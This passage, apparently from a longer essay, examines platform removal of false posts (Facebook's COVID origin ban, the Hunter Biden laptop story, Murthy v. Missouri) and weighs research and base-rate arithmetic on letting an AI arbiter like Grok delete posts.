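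## Removing false content: the backlash and the measured effects

The disputed posts stayed up whatever xAI did to Grok's answers. An AI that could delete posts would have far more power. Platforms deleted and hid false posts for years before anyone could tag Grok, which gives some evidence of how people would react. Critics still cite three decisions from that period.

### Claims that COVID-19 was man-made

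On 8 February 2021, Facebook started removing posts that called COVID-19 "man-made or manufactured". The Supreme Court noted in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that Facebook had until then demoted theories about the virus's origin, showing them to fewer people. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, announced the new rule in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (2020), a page that Facebook kept extending as its policies changed. He wrote that Facebook had consulted the World Health Organization and others, and that it might completely remove accounts that kept sharing the claim.

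The same announcement banned the claim that vaccines cause autism. Scientists had studied that claim for two decades and rejected it, but nobody had established where the virus came from.

Facebook's ban on the claim that the virus was man-made lasted 107 days. On 26 May, the company withdrew it "in light of ongoing investigations", just as President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to look into the virus's origin, Fortune (2021) reported. The theory was still unproven, but officials had begun to treat it as an open question. That July, Facebook's head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, asked colleagues why they had removed the claim rather than labelling or demoting it. The vice president for content policy replied that they had been under pressure "from the administration and others" and added, "We shouldn't have done it." The emails appear in the Washington Free Beacon's *Biden White House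 Pressured Facebook To Censor COVID Posts*, which took them from the Wall Street Journal.

The common description of this case, that Facebook banned the truth, goes too far. Rosen's text mentions only the claim that someone made the virus, and a natural virus can also leak from a laboratory. (Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Murthy*, wrote that Facebook removed posts about a leak as well.) The FBI and the Department of Energy later judged a leak more likely, while other agencies disagreed. The ban was a mistake even if the virus turns out to be natural, because Facebook treated an undecided claim as a debunked one. An arbiter that could answer "undecided" would have given Facebook no grounds for deleting the posts.

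### The New York Post's laptop story

On 14 October 2020, about three weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published a story based on material from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Twitter stopped users from sharing links to it, even in private messages, and locked the newspaper's account. Facebook demoted the story while it waited for fact-checkers to review it.

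Neither company had found the story false. In *Testimony of Jack Dorsey* (2020), Twitter's chief executive told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the company had applied a 2018 rule against spreading hacked material because the articles displayed the source documents. Users could still discuss the documents' contents. When a senator asked whether he had any evidence that the story was Russian disinformation or that the emails were fake, Dorsey answered, "We don't", according to Fox Business' *Sen. Johnson presses Twitter CEO Dorsey for evidence* (2020).

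Twitter narrowed its rule within a day, but it did not review old decisions when a policy changed, so the Post's tweets stayed blocked under the old rule. Twitter restored the account only after changing that practice too. Dorsey called the blocking of links "incorrect" in a hearing covered by The Week's *Twitter's Jack Dorsey acknowledges 'errors' in New York Post block*. He later told senators that the blocking had also made the story more visible, according to Mediaite's *Jack Dorsey Tells Senate Decision to Censor New York Post*.

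Facebook acted on a suspicion after the FBI warned it about a possible Russian operation concerning the Biden family, though not about this particular story. In a letter to Congress from Facebook's parent company (Meta, 2024), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the reporting was not Russian disinformation and that "we shouldn't have demoted the story". Meta has since stopped demoting posts in the United States while they await fact-checking.

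An AI arbiter would have shortened the wait from days to a minute but might not have improved the decision. Checking whether the emails were genuine required files that few people had, and a chatbot searching the web that afternoon would have found mostly guesses.

### Meta drops its fact-checkers

In January 2025, Meta said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and have users write notes instead, as X does. Christian Daily's *Meta to remove 'biased' fact-checking with new user-based moderation system* quotes Zuckerberg's complaint of "too many mistakes and too much censorship". He admitted that the change would probably let through more "bad stuff".

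More than 100 fact-checking organisations replied within days in the International Fact-Checking Network's *An open letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the world’s fact-checkers* (2025). Zuckerberg had called fact-checkers politically biased and said they had destroyed more trust than they created. They answered that Meta had required them to pass yearly checks of their nonpartisanship and had praised those checks. They said they had never had the power to remove posts or accounts, and that Meta's staff decided what happened to posts rated false. They also said Meta had ignored their suggestions for less intrusive labels and had exempted politicians from fact-checking against their advice.

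Meta's fact-checking partners were right that they removed nothing, but their ratings had consequences. PolitiFact, one of the partners, explained that Meta cut the distribution of posts they rated false or misleading. Someone whose post lost its audience had some reason to blame the people who rated it. Still, the partners judged the posts and Meta, a separate company, imposed the penalty. Musk controls both Grok and X, so X would lose even that separation if it deleted posts based on Grok's verdicts.

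The fact-checkers also questioned Meta's motives. Donald Trump, who was about to return to office, had threatened Zuckerberg, and he said the change was "probably" a response to those threats. If so, Zuckerberg stopped removing and demoting content because of political pressure, which he had also blamed for making him start.

### Murthy v. Missouri and what followed

Two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials for pressing platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. Lower courts ordered the officials to stop. In June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out that order by six votes to three, without deciding whether the officials had broken the law.

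The majority decided the case on standing, the rule that a plaintiff must have a personal stake that a court can do something about. The plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them because of at least one of the officials they were suing. The majority found that they had not, because platforms had their own reasons to moderate, had begun restricting the plaintiffs' COVID-19 posts before the communications in question, and by 2022 were hearing much less from the government.

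Alito thought that one plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, had shown enough to sue, and that the pressure was "blatantly unconstitutional". His dissent describes how officials argued with Facebook over particular posts. When Facebook said that a Tucker Carlson video about a vaccine did not qualify for removal and would be demoted instead, a White House official demanded to know the rule for removing posts rather than demoting them. Alito also explained that platforms are easier to pressure than newspapers because they depend on a law that shields them from liability for what users post, and because they fear antitrust suits. Zuckerberg's letter partly supports both sides. He wrote that officials "repeatedly pressured" his teams for months, but that the decisions were Meta's own.

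The plaintiffs and the Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. For ten years, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening five social networks with punishment to make them suppress lawful posts. The decree protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, and officials may still say that a post is wrong. If officials break the agreement, the court can do little more than make them retract the threat. The Brownstone Institute, a critic of pandemic restrictions, called the concessions "decorative", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026) reports that the Washington Post's editorial board was more hopeful and thought future plaintiffs could cite the agreement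 against the government. In May, the Department of Justice (2026) settled a similar suit, *Berenson v. Biden*.

The pressure continued after the Biden administration. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a court ruled against Trump's attorney general, Pam Bondi, for demanding that platforms censor speech. Disinformation researchers have also been sued. One suit accusing them of censorship was dismissed in July, but Masnick argues in *murthy v. missouri* that it had already silenced people.

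A platform that removed posts based on an AI's verdict would give officials another target for pressure. If they could get the company to change the AI's instructions, they would not need to argue about each video. The settlement would do little to prevent this, since it concerns posts on social networks and not what a chatbot says about them.

### Three different complaints

People who say that platforms "censored" these stories may mean that the decision was wrong, that nobody had the right to make it, or that the platform applied its rule unevenly. A more accurate AI would address only the first complaint.

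It could have helped with the claim that the virus was man-made, where the verdict was at fault. It would do little for someone who thinks that no company should decide, weeks before an election, whether voters can read a newspaper story. That person would still object if the laptop had turned out to be a forgery. The First Amendment restrains the government, and a private company may refuse to carry whatever it chooses, as Alito himself accepted. But people can recognise that legal right and still think the company has far too much power.

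Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the October 2020 hearing, complained of uneven treatment. According to Rev's *Tech CEOs Senate Testimony Transcript October 28*, he said the two companies' aversion to hacked material had "not always been so stringent". An AI has an advantage over human moderators here, because testers can run a flip test on it, which they can't do to a decision that executives made in one afternoon. But an AI applies whatever rule it is given, so Meta's exemption for politicians would have been just as uneven if an AI had enforced it perfectly.

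### What removal does to false content

Removing posts may do little to reduce interest in what they said. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski and colleagues, 2023) tested Facebook's vaccine rules with a comparative interrupted time series. This method compares what happened after a policy with a projection of the earlier trend, using a comparison group to account for other events. Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, but overall engagement with it did not fall. Facebook also removed some pro-vaccine content, and the anti-vaccine content became more misleading and more politically polarised. Broniatowski and colleagues attribute these results to Facebook's design, which gives determined users several other ways to reach their audience. A later review, *Prevalence of Health Misinformation on Social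 Media*, cites their research as a sign that removal may even be counterproductive.

The design can't fully rule out other causes. Facebook tightened its rules as vaccines were reaching the public, when people had more reason to argue about them, so engagement might have risen without the policy. Even so, the result is less clear than Facebook might have hoped after deleting more than 16 million items under its COVID-19 and vaccine rules, a count reported in The Express Tribune.

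Removing accounts seems to work better than removing posts, at least on the platform that removes them. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* found that a small number of accounts produced or repeatedly spread much of the misinformation, which makes them obvious targets. Twitter provided the largest test when it removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe et al., 2024) tracked more than 500,000 active users and found that misinformation fell, including among remaining users who had followed the removed accounts.

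McCabe and colleagues could not say how much of the fall the removals caused. The attack itself might have changed how people posted, and many users who spread misinformation left Twitter without being removed. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* also found a sharp drop in content from the community that the January removals targeted, with an odds ratio of 0.14, where 1 would have meant no change. The paper covers only tweets about COVID-19 vaccines.

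Some people who leave a platform take followers with them. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* reports that researchers have reached no consensus on whether removing accounts works, partly because users may move to less regulated platforms and meet more radical material there. Removal could easily limit a claim's reach and also have this effect. Suppose an account with 100,000 followers loses 90,000 of them when it moves. Far fewer people now see its claims, but the 10,000 who followed it hear less from anyone who disagrees. Whether that is a success depends on whether the aim was to limit the claim's reach or to persuade the people who believe it.

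*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* used a model built on real Twitter incidents to estimate what account bans could achieve. The researchers could delete particular accounts and rerun the simulation. They concluded that the usual measures do little alone but considerably more in combination, so a platform may not need to choose between removing everything and doing nothing.

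All these studies count posts, shares or engagement. A fall in any of these measures means that fewer people saw or repeated a claim, which matters for public health, but it doesn't mean that anyone who believed the claim accepted the platform's verdict.

### Warning labels, and who should decide

There is better evidence for labels on that point. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study in which Cameron Martel and David Rand showed true and false headlines to more than 14,000 Americans, half of whom saw fact-checkers' warnings on the false ones. The warnings cut belief in false headlines by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, sharing still fell by more than 16%, and belief fell by about 13% according to Martel and Rand's own paper.

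These are relative reductions. If 40 people in 100 would have believed a headline without a label, about 29 would believe it with one. Most believers therefore keep their belief, but the label influences even people who distrust its source, and they can still read the post. Their sharing may fall further than their belief because passing on a post marked "false" is embarrassing even for people who disagree with the label.

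The platforms' own figures are more impressive but weaker as evidence. Facebook reported in April 2020 that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the content. It gave no figure for similar posts without a warning, and people scroll past most posts anyway. Twitter labelled about 300,000 tweets around the 2020 election and estimated that quote tweets of them fell by 29%, partly because it showed people a prompt before they shared. About a quarter of the people who saw the tweets saw them before they were labelled.

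A platform can also try to reduce misinformation without ruling on what is true. Glauser reports a study of 33 million Facebook users in which advertisements asked people to think about accuracy before sharing. Among users who had shared misinformation before, sharing of it fell by 2.6%, measured over an hour. The effect is small, but this method does not require users to trust an arbiter.

Experiments on attribution mostly concern verdicts and labels, so there is little evidence on whether people resent deletion more when an AI does it. A reader who tolerates the label "an AI rated this false" may still object when an AI removes the post. Pan and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing this in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them: paid contractors, an algorithm,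 a panel of experts or a jury of users. People considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries. But whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it, which suggests that choosing the right judge is unlikely to reconcile people to decisions they disagree with.

The make-up of a jury also seems to matter. In a later experiment by Martel and colleagues, which Glauser also describes, both Democrats and Republicans preferred experts to ordinary people. A jury of ordinary people could match or beat the experts if it was large, discussed the case and had equal numbers from each side. An AI could prepare evidence for such a jury, though no jury could hear every case on a large platform.

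### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 posts, of which 2% are false, and uses an AI that is right 95% of the time about true and false posts alike. The AI deletes every post it judges false.

- Of the 20,000 false posts, it removes 95%, or 19,000.
- Of the 980,000 true posts, it wrongly removes 5%, or 49,000.

Of the posts the AI deleted, 72% were true. The AI judges most posts correctly, but true posts outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so the small fraction of true posts it wrongly deletes still outnumbers the false posts it catches. A program that never deleted anything would be more accurate, judging 98% of posts correctly. The AI's deletions do, however, reduce false posts from 2% of what people can read to about 0.1%.

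The share of deletions that are correct rises quickly as the AI becomes more accurate. It reaches half when the AI's error rate equals the share of posts that are false, which is 2% here, so the AI would need to be 98% accurate.

| Who decides | False posts removed | True posts removed | Share of removals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, right 95% of the time | 19,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| AI, 98% | 19,600 | 19,600 | 50% |
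| AI, 99% | 19,800 | 9,800 | 67% |
| AI, 99.9% | 19,980 | 980 | 95% |
| AI at 95%, then a person at 95% | 18,050 | 2,450 | 88% |
| AI at 95%, then a person at 75% | 14,250 | 12,250 | 54% |

In the last two rows, a person checks everything the AI flags, and the platform deletes only what both judge false. If the reviewer is as accurate as the AI, nearly all the true posts stay up, and the reviewer wrongly clears only 950 false ones. But 68,000 reviews at ten minutes each would take about 11,300 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person. Ten minutes would not have been enough to check the video of Renee Good.

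The 75% is the rough estimate of professional fact-checkers' accuracy, based on their agreement with one another on posts that X users had questioned. Those posts were probably harder to judge than average, so the last row may be too pessimistic. But both rows assume that the person and the AI make independent mistakes. A tired reviewer who sees "false, 95% confident" will often just agree, and then the second check adds little.

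Platforms save labour by applying one fact-check to many posts. In March 2020, Facebook used about 4,000 fact-check articles to put warnings on about 40 million posts, or about 10,000 posts per article. At that ratio, it is worth having a person spend hours on one claim, but one wrong ruling also leads to about 10,000 wrong warnings or, under a stricter policy, 10,000 wrong deletions.

The platform could instead delete a post only when the AI is nearly certain. If it then caught half the false posts and wrongly removed one true post in 1,000, it would delete 10,000 false posts and 980 true ones, so 91% of the deletions would be correct. The other 10,000 false posts would stay up, perhaps with a label.

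An AI that judges only the posts people question would also make a larger share of its removals correctly. Grok rated about half of the posts that X users questioned in early 2026 as true. If half of 10,000 questioned posts are false, the 95% accurate AI from the earlier example would remove 4,750 false posts and 250 true ones. 95% of its removals would then be correct, compared with 28% when it checks the whole platform. However, people would learn to question any post they wanted removed.

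Even at 95% accuracy, a biased AI could delete more true posts from one side than the other. If each party's supporters wrote half of the 980,000 true posts, and the AI deleted 6% of one side's and 4% of the other's, it would remove 29,400 true posts from one side and 19,600 from the other.

Real platforms are much larger than this example. Twitter labelled 300,000 tweets about the 2020 election in just over two weeks. Those were 0.2% of all tweets about the election in that period, so the total was about 150 million. At the rates assumed here, the AI that is 95% accurate would have deleted more than seven million true tweets.

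### What deletion takes away

Deleting a post gives no evidence to someone who wondered whether it was true. Ben, who thinks he saw the car hit the agent, learns only that somebody did not want him to say so. Chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by responding to the believer's own evidence, which deletion does not do.

A ban can also make the absence of evidence uninformative. Suppose Dana searched Facebook in March 2021 for good evidence that the virus was man-made and found nothing. Before the ban, this would have counted slightly against the theory, because people who believed it would have posted whatever evidence they had. During the ban, she might have found nothing whether or not any existed. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio of her empty search was close to 1, so it should barely have changed her belief. A ban therefore weakens the case against a false claim for anyone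 who knows about the ban.

Outsiders also can't check deleted posts, because they can't see them. Wack and Warren could compare Grok's verdicts with Community Notes only for posts that still existed. Nobody outside Facebook can sample its 16 million deleted items to count how many were false. A platform could partly fix this by keeping an archive for auditors, or a public entry giving the claim, the reason and the date. But repeating the claim in full would partly defeat the purpose of removing it.

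Platforms that change a rule may not undo the decisions they made under it. In its May 2021 announcement, Facebook promised to stop removing the claim that COVID-19 was man-made but did not mention restoring posts it had already removed. Twitter kept enforcing its decision against the New York Post after abandoning the rule behind it. An AI could reopen thousands of such cases overnight, which human moderators never had time to do. But a restored post arrives after the argument is over, and a successful appeal cannot make up for the three weeks a story about a candidate lost before the vote, when it mattered most.

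### Where the harm is immediate

Facebook's early pandemic rule was much narrower than the one that caused the trouble. In April 2020 it removed misinformation that could lead to "imminent physical harm", such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. It labelled and demoted other false claims. The bleach rule is easy to defend because someone who believes the post may die before they see a correction. The evidence that drinking bleach is dangerous is not going to change, and little is lost if Facebook mistakenly deletes a few harmless jokes about it.

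A simple comparison captures this. Let *q* be the probability that a claim is false, *H* the extra harm that deletion would prevent beyond what a label would, and *L* the loss from deleting the claim if it is true. Deletion is worthwhile only if:

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

For bleach, *q* is almost 1 and *H* is enormous. For the origin of the virus, *q* was uncertain and *H* was small, because believing that a laboratory made the virus doesn't make anyone sick. *L* included the chance of hindering an investigation into a pandemic. If *L* is ten times *H*, the arbiter needs to be more than 91% sure that the claim is false. An AI can estimate *q*, but *H* and *L* involve judgements about what matters, and Americans disagree about those even when they agree on the facts. But severe harm made participants in the survey by Kozyreva and colleagues more willing to remove a post.

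False instructions about voting resemble the bleach case. Twitter's 2020 rules allowed it to label or remove them, and a post giving the wrong election day misleads voters before raters from both camps have approved a note. An AI can look up the official answer, and the same false post tends to return every election. Martel told Glauser that AI is very helpful with well-debunked theories and often-repeated myths, but much weaker on breaking news. That suggests letting an AI find new copies of claims that people have already judged, and leaving new claims for people to judge.

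Any such exception will tend to grow. In April 2020, Facebook's list of dangerous falsehoods already put the claim that physical distancing doesn't work next to the claim about bleach, although researchers still had to measure how well distancing works, and where. By February 2021 the list also included the claim that the virus was man-made. A platform could slow this growth if it had to name the harm, who would suffer it and how soon, and if each deletion rule expired unless someone renewed it with current evidence. The rule against the man-made claim would have been hard to justify under such a test when it was introduced.

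Cases are hardest when the harm is immediate and the facts are new, as when the fake portrait of the agent in Minneapolis led furious strangers to target innocent men named Steve Grove. No fact-checker had ruled yet, and waiting for one would have left the men exposed. For a day or so, a platform could have hidden posts naming a private person as the killer, without deciding who the killer was, and restored any that proved accurate. The gun shop owner in Missouri needed that protection, and he also needed to keep his own account.
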